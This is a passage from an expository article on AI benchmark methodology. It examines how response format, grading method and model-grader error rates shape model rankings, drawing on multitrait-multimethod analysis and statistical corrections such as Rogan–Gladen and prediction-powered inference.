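Outside the cervical spine scenario there were 10 flips, compared with about 8.6 expected by chance. The chance estimate is probably too high, because some systems would probably pass or fail a scenario every time, so the format may have a real effect that this comparison misses. The cervical spine scenario is the most likely place for such an effect. All six of its flips go the same way, which would happen about once in 32 times if each flip were equally likely to go either way. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the systems tended to make the same mistakes.

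At least one flip, DeepSeek's on the pelvic case, has a more mundane cause. The model passed only in free response because its multiple-choice answer was that the CT scan had not been uploaded. The two versions also had different standards for a pass. Physicians failed a multiple-choice response with the right option if it relied on a misread image, so ClinEdge's multiple-choice verdicts are stricter than grading with an ordinary answer key.

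The grading notes suggest two ways format could matter. In free response, a system can pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, while multiple choice forces it to commit to one. On the leg injuries, the options seem to have helped some systems towards a diagnosis they missed in free response. These effects would change verdicts in opposite directions, which matches the results, but chance would also produce that pattern.

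Repeated attempts would separate format from chance. Let a system pass an item with probability $p$ in one format and $q$ in the other. A pair of attempts in different formats disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two attempts in the same format disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

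If a system passes 60% of the time in one format and 40% in the other, two attempts in different formats disagree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two attempts in the same format. The increase in disagreement is the square of the difference in pass rates, so even a large format effect adds little disagreement. A study of 42 pairs could not detect an increase that small. Comparing average pass rates over many attempts would be a more sensitive test.

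ClinEdge and the news study don't contradict each other, because ClinEdge is about individual verdicts and the news study is about how models rank. A net loss of 16 points on 850 pairs means at least 134 verdicts in the news study also flipped. ClinEdge can't settle any question about ranking, because six of its seven systems tied on the multiple-choice cases and even the best and worst systems overall were statistically indistinguishable.

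### When format changes the order

The guessing formula explains why format often changes only the level. If models gain nothing from the options except lucky guesses, the multiple-choice score rises steadily with the free-response score and the order stays the same. The gaps shrink to $(k-1)/k$ of their size, or three quarters with four options. For two models,

$$M_1 - M_2 = \frac{k-1}{k}(F_1 - F_2) + (E_1 - E_2)$$

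The order reverses only if the weaker model gains enough extra from the options to overcome its deficit. With four options, a model that leads by 4 points in free response falls behind in multiple choice if the other model's $E$ is more than 3 points higher. Reversals should therefore be common between models with similar scores and rare between models whose scores are far apart. They should also be more likely when the models use the options differently, for instance if only one of them reasons with the options in view.

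Developers can produce such a difference through training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. The table shows results for GLM4-9B, a small open-weight model, on questions it had not trained on.

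| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Partly mixed, same amount | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Fully mixed, about twice as much | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice alone added 5.5 points in that format and nothing on open questions. Of the two models trained on the same amount of data, the one trained only on multiple choice scored 1.6 points higher in that format and 4.1 points lower on open questions. Chandak and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among commercial and open-weight models, but here it is known to come from the difference in training format.

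The share of questions solved in all four formats looks very low partly because it can't exceed the lowest single-format score. Before training, that lowest score was 24.8%, and the model solved about half that share in all four formats. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the rewriting, since human checkers judged that about 8% of the rewrites did not preserve the original answer. Mixed training helped much less on a separate set of reasoning tasks. Full mixing raised accuracy on open questions from 23.4% to 24.6%, while training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%.

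A change in the ranking of models also needs to be larger than a trivial edit would cause. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes the control for this that ClinEdge lacks. It scores 31 models on multiple-choice questions under six alternative schemes and compares each ranking with the usual one by accuracy. It also rewords the usual instructions to measure how much the ranking changes when the substance stays the same. Asking models to eliminate wrong options, give a probability for every option or keep answering until they were right changed the ranking more than rewording did. Deducting points for wrong answers left the ranking close to the usual one, probably in part because models rarely declined to answer on the easier tests.

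Some changes to the options make a test harder without changing how models rank. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), several questions share one pool of options, and a model must assign the right answer to each. On QuALITY, a reading test, the strongest model answered every question correctly in 79% of groups when each question had its own options, and in 68% when the options were pooled. The ranking of five models stayed the same as the groups grew from three questions to six. Pooling may be enough for a developer who wants to track progress on an ageing benchmark. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' questions should test it without options, particularly if the candidates' multiple-choice scores are close.

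## Do benchmarks agree because of what they measure or how they are scored?

Most tables of model scores don't include the same questions in two formats, so researchers infer what benchmarks have in common from how strongly their scores correlate. But two benchmarks may rank models alike because they measure the same construct or because they share a response format or a grader, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

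### Several constructs, each measured in several ways

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several constructs, or traits, by each of several methods and correlating every test with every other. Suppose AI evaluators did this for reasoning and for refusal of harmful requests, testing each construct once by multiple choice and once with free responses graded by a model. The correlations across a group of models might look like this invented example.

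| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Reasoning, model-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.40 | | |
| Reasoning, model-graded | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Refusal, model-graded | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The 0.50 correlation between the two tests of each construct is the evidence of convergent validity here. To check discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske would first compare it with the 0.10 correlation between tests that share neither construct nor method, and then with the 0.40 correlation between tests that share only a method, which is a harder standard to meet. They also wanted the constructs to relate to each other in the same pattern under every method.

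The method effect is the gap between 0.40 and 0.10, because the constructs differ in both cases and only the method changes. The table assumes that half the variation in each score comes from the construct, 30% from the method and 20% from noise. It also assumes that the two constructs correlate at 0.2 and the two methods not at all. Then

$$r_{\text{same method only}} = 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.40, \qquad r_{\text{neither}} = 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.10$$

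and the gap recovers the method's 30%. If the construct accounted for 30% and the method for 50%, tests of the same construct would correlate at only 0.30, and tests sharing only a method at 0.56. An evaluator who had only the two multiple-choice tests would see the 0.56 and might well conclude that reasoning and refusal are closely related.

Campbell and Fiske found that in most published psychological data, different traits measured the same way correlated more strongly than the same trait measured in different ways. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16.

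Their design needs at least two constructs and two methods, since otherwise a high correlation could come from either. Later psychologists tried to fix its limits. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error. If two tests would correlate at 0.80 without measurement error, but only half the variation in each score is reliable, the observed correlation is $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.40$. A weak correlation between two tests of the same construct may therefore mean only that the tests are noisy.

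### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They took each benchmark's stated purpose from the paper that introduced it and grouped similar purposes under one label, or "concept". For example, they put a benchmark described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". The study covered 53 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

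The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered uninformative or unreliable, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of the other 48. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, and did so just as well across concepts as within them. For example, a model's rank on a reasoning test predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all.

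Desai and colleagues also analysed single items on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores. They used a model in which the probability that model $m$ passes item $i$ depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they combined the two score matrices and hid a fifth of the cells. They then predicted the hidden cells twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The table shows how much the second ability added to the AUC.

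| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Capability, same concept | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Safety, same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal tests check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Models that score well on refusal tests tend to score badly on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. One general readiness to refuse could explain both results. The single-ability model can't represent a trait that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other, so the large gain for this pair doesn't prove that there are two separate tendencies.

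The method may also partly explain why the results did not separate reasoning from knowledge. The researchers limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens and usually told models to reply with only a letter. Models that needed to write out their steps could not, which may have made the reasoning tests more like tests of recall.

### Shared format against shared concept

To compare the effects of concept and format, Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and ran a regression on every pair of them. In simplified form, if $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$, the regression is

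$$r_{jk} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}} C_{jk} + \beta_{\text{format}} F_{jk} + \text{error}$$

where $C_{jk}$ is 1 if the two benchmarks share a concept and 0 if not, and $F_{jk}$ does the same for format. The format coefficient then estimates how much higher the correlation is when two benchmarks share a format, among pairs equally alike in concept. Pairs are not independent observations, since each benchmark appears in many of them. The researchers therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks and repeats the regression to see how large a coefficient chance would produce.

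| How the formats are divided | Shared format | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice; free response with exact matching; free response with a model grader | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model grader; everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, the coefficients for concept and format are both larger than chance would explain, and the format coefficient is twice as large as the concept coefficient. With two formats, the effect of concept disappears. Desai and colleagues conclude that a shared model-grading format predicts similarity better than a shared concept does. Multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks did not separate as clearly, so most of the format effect seems to involve model grading.

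The result describes these correlations accurately, but it is weak evidence that grading causes them. Every model-graded benchmark in the regression is a refusal test, and only one refusal test, SGBench's multiple-choice version, has a different format. In the study's lists, 20 benchmarks have one of the three labels, which makes 190 pairs. With two formats, the pairs divide as follows.

| | Same format | Different format |
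|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concept | 26 | 90 |

In 155 of the 190 pairs, concept and format either both match or both differ, so these pairs can't show which one matters. SGBench's multiple-choice test is in all nine pairs that share only a concept and in ten of the 26 that share only a format. Each of the other 16 consists of a reasoning test and a comprehension test, and the study had already found that capability concepts are hard to tell apart.

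A regression on these pairs could give format a positive coefficient even if format had no effect. Suppose that reasoning and comprehension tests form one group and refusal tests another, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and −0.1 between them. The regression would give 0.27 for format and 0.34 for concept, because it treats the reasoning and comprehension tests as different concepts that share a format. If SGBench's multiple-choice test also ranked models the way a capability test does, the coefficients would be 0.60 for format and zero for concept, close to the published 0.526 and −0.058.

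The published result therefore depends heavily on why this one test behaves as it does. It correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks, and it groups with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the graded refusal tests. This may be because of its format or because of what it measures. It asks a model to choose between two options, while the graded tests check whether the model turns down a harmful request. A model may know which option is safer and still comply when someone asks for help with a crime. If so, the two kinds of test measure different things, and their disagreement is not a scoring artefact. The item-level results give this some support. Adding a second ability improved predictions by 0.035 and 0.030 when this test was paired with each of the two reasoning benchmarks, more than for a typical pair of safety and capability tests.

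The over-refusal tests are the study's best evidence that using model graders is not enough on its own to make benchmarks agree. Several of these tests come from the same benchmarks as the refusal tests and use the same graders, yet the two groups rank models in nearly opposite orders. The regression left out the over-refusal tests, and including them would probably have lowered the format coefficient.

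General ability is another possible explanation. Strong models do well on most capability tests, and nearly all of those use multiple choice or a program grader. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this common factor. If two tests correlate at $r$ and each correlates at $g$ with general ability, the correlation that remains after removing ability is

$$\frac{r - g^2}{1 - g^2}$$

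After adjusting for general ability with $g = 0.85$, a correlation of 0.80 between two reasoning tests falls to 0.28, while one of 0.72 between a reasoning test and a knowledge test falls to about zero. This gap suggests that reasoning and knowledge are different concepts. The same adjustment might shrink the format coefficient, but it could also remove a real format effect if the estimate of general ability came mostly from multiple-choice tests.

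The researchers' robustness checks do not address these problems. The difference between the format and concept coefficients was 0.43 among models released before October 2024 and 0.84 among later ones, so weak older models do not explain it. But both groups were tested on the same benchmarks, so format and concept overlapped equally in both. Replacing the default grader, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks left the difference unchanged at 0.58. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one grader's quirks, but it could still come from something many graders have in common.

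*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judging the accuracy of other models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. If such a model graded both a chemistry test and a history test without reference answers, models that shared its misconceptions would score higher on both, and scores on the two tests would correlate more strongly. Refusal graders are less prone to this error because they only need to decide whether a model refused.

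### Race, gender and the design of bias tests

The study's tests of social bias come closer to the crossed design that Campbell and Fiske proposed. Several benchmarks score race and gender separately, so racial bias and gender bias are the constructs and the benchmarks are the methods. If the scores measured each bias as a general tendency, gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree more closely than the gender and race scores from one benchmark.

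Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same group. A model may well treat race and gender in similar ways, which would explain a high correlation within a benchmark but not why different tests of gender bias agree so poorly. This is stronger evidence of a method effect than the format regression. But the "method" here includes the benchmark's task and questions as well as its scoring rule, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from scoring alone.

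Scoring may also affect what BBQ, one of these benchmarks, measures. For example, BBQ says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Desai and colleagues suggest that BBQ may measure reasoning.

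The explanation is plausible, but BBQ accuracy and most of the reasoning tests are also scored the same way, by the percentage of correct answers. Several other bias tests instead measure how differently a model treats two groups. BBQ also has a score of this kind, calculated from the same answers, so comparing how its two scores correlate with reasoning would help separate the effect of content from that of scoring. The bias tests also correlate so weakly with one another that almost any good one might correlate better with something else. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only one of the study's bias tests that the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported at release.

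### Correct answers in the wrong form

Exact matching can also change a ranking when models answer in a form that the program grader doesn't accept. Fourteen of the study's benchmarks and three of its models also appear in HELM, the older evaluation suite. On four of those benchmarks, all with free responses and exact matching, the study's rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.25 with HELM's. The average for the other ten was 0.74. HELM first shows models a few worked examples, which teach them the expected form of an answer, while Desai and colleagues gave no examples.

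The two averages are poor evidence for this explanation. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The researchers also separated the four benchmarks because they disagreed with HELM, so their average was bound to be low. The ten benchmarks that the researchers kept average 0.74. Four of these are free-response and reproduced HELM's order, apart from one tie, so the six multiple-choice benchmarks must average about 0.6, and some of them must have reordered the models too.

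The models' answers are more convincing evidence that scoring affects the results. On Dyck, a test of matching brackets, Llama 2 70B produced nothing that the scoring program could grade. bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, includes 52 questions that ask for a two-step route such as "west north" but tell the model to answer in a single word. A model that follows the instruction fails, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. Some benchmarks also cut responses off after 25 tokens, before a model that begins with an explanation reaches its answer.

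Desai and colleagues left these four benchmarks out of the later analysis. That was sensible for studying concepts, but it removed the clearest cases where scoring distorted the results, so the format regression may understate the difference between exact matching and multiple choice.

A scoring rule can also make one tendency look like another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Its low score could reflect ignorance or caution, and the difference matters to someone worried that a user might get around the refusals.

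### What factors and capability indices inherit

Researchers often reduce a score matrix to a few underlying abilities. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. For the invented tests of reasoning and refusal, it gives the following components.

| Component | Construct 50%, method 30% | Construct 30%, method 50% |
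|---|---|---|
| Average of all four tests | 50% | 48% |
| Reasoning against refusal | 25% | 17% |
| Multiple choice against model-graded | 20% | 30% |
| Remainder | 5% | 5% |

When the method accounts for more of each score than the construct does, models differ most, after overall performance, in how their scores vary between response formats. An analyst who has all four tests can see this. If the matrix held only multiple-choice reasoning tests and model-graded refusal tests, the format and construct components would merge into one, and the analyst would probably name it after the constructs.

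Factor analysis, the usual alternative to principal component analysis, explains the correlations between tests through a few hidden factors and gives each test its own error term. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that this is better for AI benchmarks because principal components don't account for errors caused by a benchmark's phrasing or output requirements. This works for errors specific to one benchmark, but the usual factor model assumes that the errors of different tests are unrelated. If ten benchmarks share a grader that favours the same language models, their errors are related, and the grader's preference will appear in the factors as if it were an ability.

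Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. Using an ordinary factor analysis, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation in test scores. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. Using a new statistical model that included size and rescaled the scores, Kearns instead found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

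The rescaling alone seems to have split the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with rescaled scores and no information about size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. If $B$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ the score expected from guessing, the rescaled score is, apart from constants,

$$\log \frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

With two options, $c$, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 0.5. An improvement from 70% to 75% adds 0.41 to the rescaled score, while one from 90% to 95% adds 0.81. Rescaling doesn't change the answers or the ranking on each test, but the matrix now appears to contain three abilities instead of one. The new factors still rise with model size, and one follows it more closely than the original factor did. Including size improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity, but it did not account for the loss of the dominant factor.

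Kearns also tested whether the new model's factors predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Even accurate prediction would not show that the factors are abilities, because every set of puzzles was multiple choice, and skill at answering multiple-choice questions would help predict the missing scores just as reasoning would. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

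Campbell and Fiske describe how a conclusion drawn from one method can fail when a second is added. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which seemed to support the idea of a general attitude to authority. When the same people also filled in a checklist, the interview and checklist measures of their attitude towards their boss correlated at −0.10.

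Researchers have begun to propose the multitrait-multimethod design for language models, but not yet in a form that would settle whether benchmarks agree because of how they are scored. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to the prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, as the methods. It also excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, which make up much of a typical capability index.

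A single index averages many benchmarks, and averaging removes only errors that differ between them. Suppose that $k$ tests measure the same construct and are spread evenly over $g$ unrelated methods, with the 50%, 30% and 20% shares from the first example. The variance of the average is

$$0.50 + \frac{0.30}{g} + \frac{0.20}{k}$$

When an index combines ten tests that all use one method, almost no noise remains, but the method accounts for 37% of the variation in the index. Adding ninety more tests of the same kind would leave that share at 37%. Spreading the original ten over five unrelated methods would reduce it to about 10%.

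## How to test whether a rubric distorts the construct

Correlations between existing benchmarks rarely separate the effects of scoring from those of content, because benchmarks usually differ in both. An evaluator who has the responses, or can collect new ones, can instead change one part of the scoring procedure at a time and check the results against expert judgement.

### State the construct and the decision

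Before looking at any results, the evaluator should write down what the test is meant to measure and how the score will be used. A law firm might use a test of legal analysis to choose a model whose memos a lawyer will correct, or to decide whether a model can send memos to clients unreviewed. A rubric that suits one of these uses may distort the results for the other. The evaluator should also list the skills that are not supposed to count, such as producing valid JSON, in order to check in later steps whether they affected the scores.

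Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Without a definition, an evaluator who finds that two rubrics rank models differently has no grounds for preferring either rubric. The choice of definition also determines whether the order or the level of the scores matters more, although it doesn't detect distortion by itself.

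### Rescore fixed responses under rival rubrics

The evaluator then keeps the responses fixed and changes the weights, the scoring rule, the grader or the rubric's wording, one at a time. The evaluator should choose the alternatives in advance, and each should be one that someone could defend for the stated decision, because trying enough arbitrary alternatives can reverse almost any ranking of close competitors.

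*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks whether cited sources support the claims in AI answers to veterinary questions. It rates the harm each claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 to 5, and raises that rating to a power to get the claim's weight. With the chosen power, 2.426, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight if all five ratings are equally common, compared with a third with a power of 1. Kartáč and colleagues tried four powers from 1 to 3, and the method's agreement with experts hardly changed.

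They also removed the detailed descriptions of the five harm levels from the grader's instructions. The correlation between Gemini 3.6 Flash's harm ratings and the experts' fell from 0.732 to 0.670, but the correlation for the combined score fell only from 0.750 to 0.743. A change that reduces agreement with experts on one part of a rubric may have little effect on agreement on the final score, so evaluators should check both.

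Changing the grader can change how strongly scores support a conclusion, even if the ranking stays the same. Rao and Callison-Burch (*Autorubric*, 2026) had two models grade reports by three research agents on 65 questions, using the same 931 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Google's agent 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.810 and 0.771. Google's agent led both times, but the gap was statistically significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. In the benchmark developers' own results, graded by the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's agent led by 0.703 to 0.693.

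Rescoring the same responses with different rubrics shows whether the choice of rubric affects the results, but not which rubric is right. A ranking that stays the same under every rubric may still be wrong if all the rubrics share a flaw, such as ignoring invented facts.

### Collect new responses when the format changes

Nobody can rescore a multiple-choice answer as a free response, so a test of response format needs new responses. Each model should answer the same items several times in each format. Without those repeats, the evaluator cannot separate the effect of format from chance, as with ClinEdge's 42 pairs of verdicts.

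If a model makes $n$ attempts in each format, chance variation between attempts gives the difference in its pass rates a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

The standard error is 5 percentage points for 200 attempts and 2.2 points for 1,000. A format changes the ranking only if one model gains more from it than another does, and the standard error of that difference in gains can reach 7.1 points for 200 attempts and 3.2 points for 1,000. Applying the result to items outside the test adds uncertainty, because format may matter more for some items than for others.

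To check whether an output format such as JSON is distorting scores, Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether models can produce the format, and letting them retry. A model that fails only because of a misplaced bracket can then correct it, and the rise in its score is an estimate of how much the format had lowered it.

Each repeated grading also has to be a new response from the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study of model graders in which the software relaying requests initially returned a stored copy of the first verdict for 99.8% of repeated requests. The graders would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for each response.

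The better format depends on whether the model's users will need it to choose answers or to produce them. Even a large, well-measured difference in results between formats doesn't show which one is better.

### Have experts grade passes and failures blind

Experts should grade a sample of responses from every model, including some that the grader passed and some that it failed, so that they can find both bad work it accepted and good work it rejected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer transactions. A near-zero failure rate from such a grader does not show that failures are rare.

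The experts should not know which model wrote a response or what verdict the grader gave. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the model grader's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards that verdict. Two experts should grade part of the sample independently to measure how much they disagree with each other.

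An evaluator can test a rubric by asking experts whether a response meets each criterion and, separately, whether they would accept the work for its stated purpose. The second question is needed because the first checks only the grader. If the experts disagree with the grader about whether the response meets the criteria, the grader may be wrong. If they agree with the grader but would reject work that scored well, the rubric is probably missing something.

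### Correct the pass rate for the grader's errors

The expert sample also provides the grader's error rates. Let $T$ be the true share of good responses, $s$ the share of good responses that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of bad responses that it accepts. The observed pass rate $P$ combines deserved and undeserved passes:

$$P = sT + f(1-T)$$

Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{P - f}{s - f}$$

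This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, developed in medical statistics to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. When METR divided merge rates by 0.68, it applied the special case in which $f$ is zero.

If the grader has the same error rates for two models, A and B, then

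$$P_A - P_B = (s-f)(T_A - T_B)$$

The grader's errors shrink the gap but keep the order, as long as the rate at which it accepts good work ($s$) is higher than the rate at which it accepts bad work ($f$). If $s$ equals $f$, its verdicts contain no information about quality, and if $s$ is lower than $f$, the order reverses.

Even a fairly accurate grader can reverse the order of two models if its error rates differ between them. In the following invented example, the grader wrongly passes B's bad work more often than A's.

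| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Good work accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Bad work accepted | 5% | 25% |
| Deserved passes | 0.570 | 0.5225 |
| Undeserved passes | 0.020 | 0.1125 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.590 | 0.635 |

B appears to lead by 4.5 points, although A is better by 5. The order reverses as soon as the grader accepts more than 15% of B's bad work. Applying the correction with each model's own error rates recovers the true values:

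$$T_A = \frac{0.59 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.60, \qquad T_B = \frac{0.635 - 0.25}{0.95 - 0.25} = 0.55$$

An evaluator who used the average of 15% for both models would get 0.55 for A and 0.61 for B. The correction would enlarge B's false lead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. Two other models graded the answers. The table shows several estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

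| Estimate | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both graders barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference $s-f$ was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so it becomes very unstable when the difference is small. With separate error rates, the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide.

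The last row uses a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the true accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all responses and its pass rate on the sample:

$$\hat{T} = T_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(P_{\text{all}} - P_{\text{sample}})$$

With a poor grader, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the true labels. This method found the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the error rates are this high, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

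Similar error rates across models offer some reassurance, but a correction that treats them as equal can still produce a false gap. On the mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the graders' error rates did not differ significantly between them. The correction still put Qwen ahead by 9 points with one grader and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

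### How many expert verdicts the correction needs

Error rates estimated from a sample are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ responses that only the grader has scored, and expert verdicts on $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{P(1-P)}{n} + \frac{(1-T)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{T^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

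Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has 1,000 graded responses from each model, and experts have labelled another 200 from each, 100 as good and 100 as bad. The standard error of the corrected gap is about 4.6 points. The correction removes B's false lead, but 400 expert labels are too few to establish A's true lead of 5 points.

Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 455 randomly chosen expert verdicts per model, even with unlimited graded responses. Without the grader, experts would need to judge about 780 responses per model for the same precision. This grader therefore saves experts considerable work, but a less accurate one might save none. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a grader equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat expert verdicts alone. None of the seven graders they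 tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled cases of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

The way the evaluator draws the sample also matters. Suppose that experts label 100 of B's passes and 100 of its failures. They will find about 82 good responses among the passes and 8 among the failures. Calculating $f$ directly from these counts gives 18 wrongly accepted responses out of 110 bad ones, or 16% instead of the true 25%, because failures make up half the sample but only 36.5% of B's responses. The corrected rate would be 0.63. The evaluator should instead weight each group by its real share:

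$$0.635 \times 0.823 + 0.365 \times 0.075 = 0.55$$

All these methods correct a score towards expert verdicts. If the experts only checked the rubric's criteria, the corrected score accurately estimates how often responses satisfy the rubric, even if the rubric distorts the construct.

### Split the variation among models, items and graders

Expert verdicts are expensive, so evaluators often use several model graders instead. If every grader scores every model on every item, a method called generalizability theory can split the variation in scores into its sources. Some variation comes from differences in model quality, item difficulty and grader severity. The rest comes from noise and from interactions, such as a model doing unusually well on certain items or a grader giving a certain model unusually high scores.

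Difficult items and severe graders lower every model's score equally, so they don't affect the ranking. Interactions that involve the model do. If $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the variance of the model-by-item interaction, $\sigma^2_{mg}$ that of the model-by-grader interaction and $\sigma^2_r$ everything left over, the error variance for comparing models on $n_i$ items with $n_g$ graders is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_i n_g}$$

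The reliability of the comparison is $\sigma^2_m / (\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})$, where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models. Adding items reduces the error from $\sigma^2_{mi}$ and $\sigma^2_r$ but not from $\sigma^2_{mg}$, because a grader that favours a model favours it on new items too. The table shows an invented case with $\sigma^2_m = 1$, $\sigma^2_{mi} = 3$, $\sigma^2_{mg} = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2_r = 6$.

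| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 30 items | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 grader, 300 items | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 grader, unlimited items | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 graders, 30 items | 0.45 | 0.69 |

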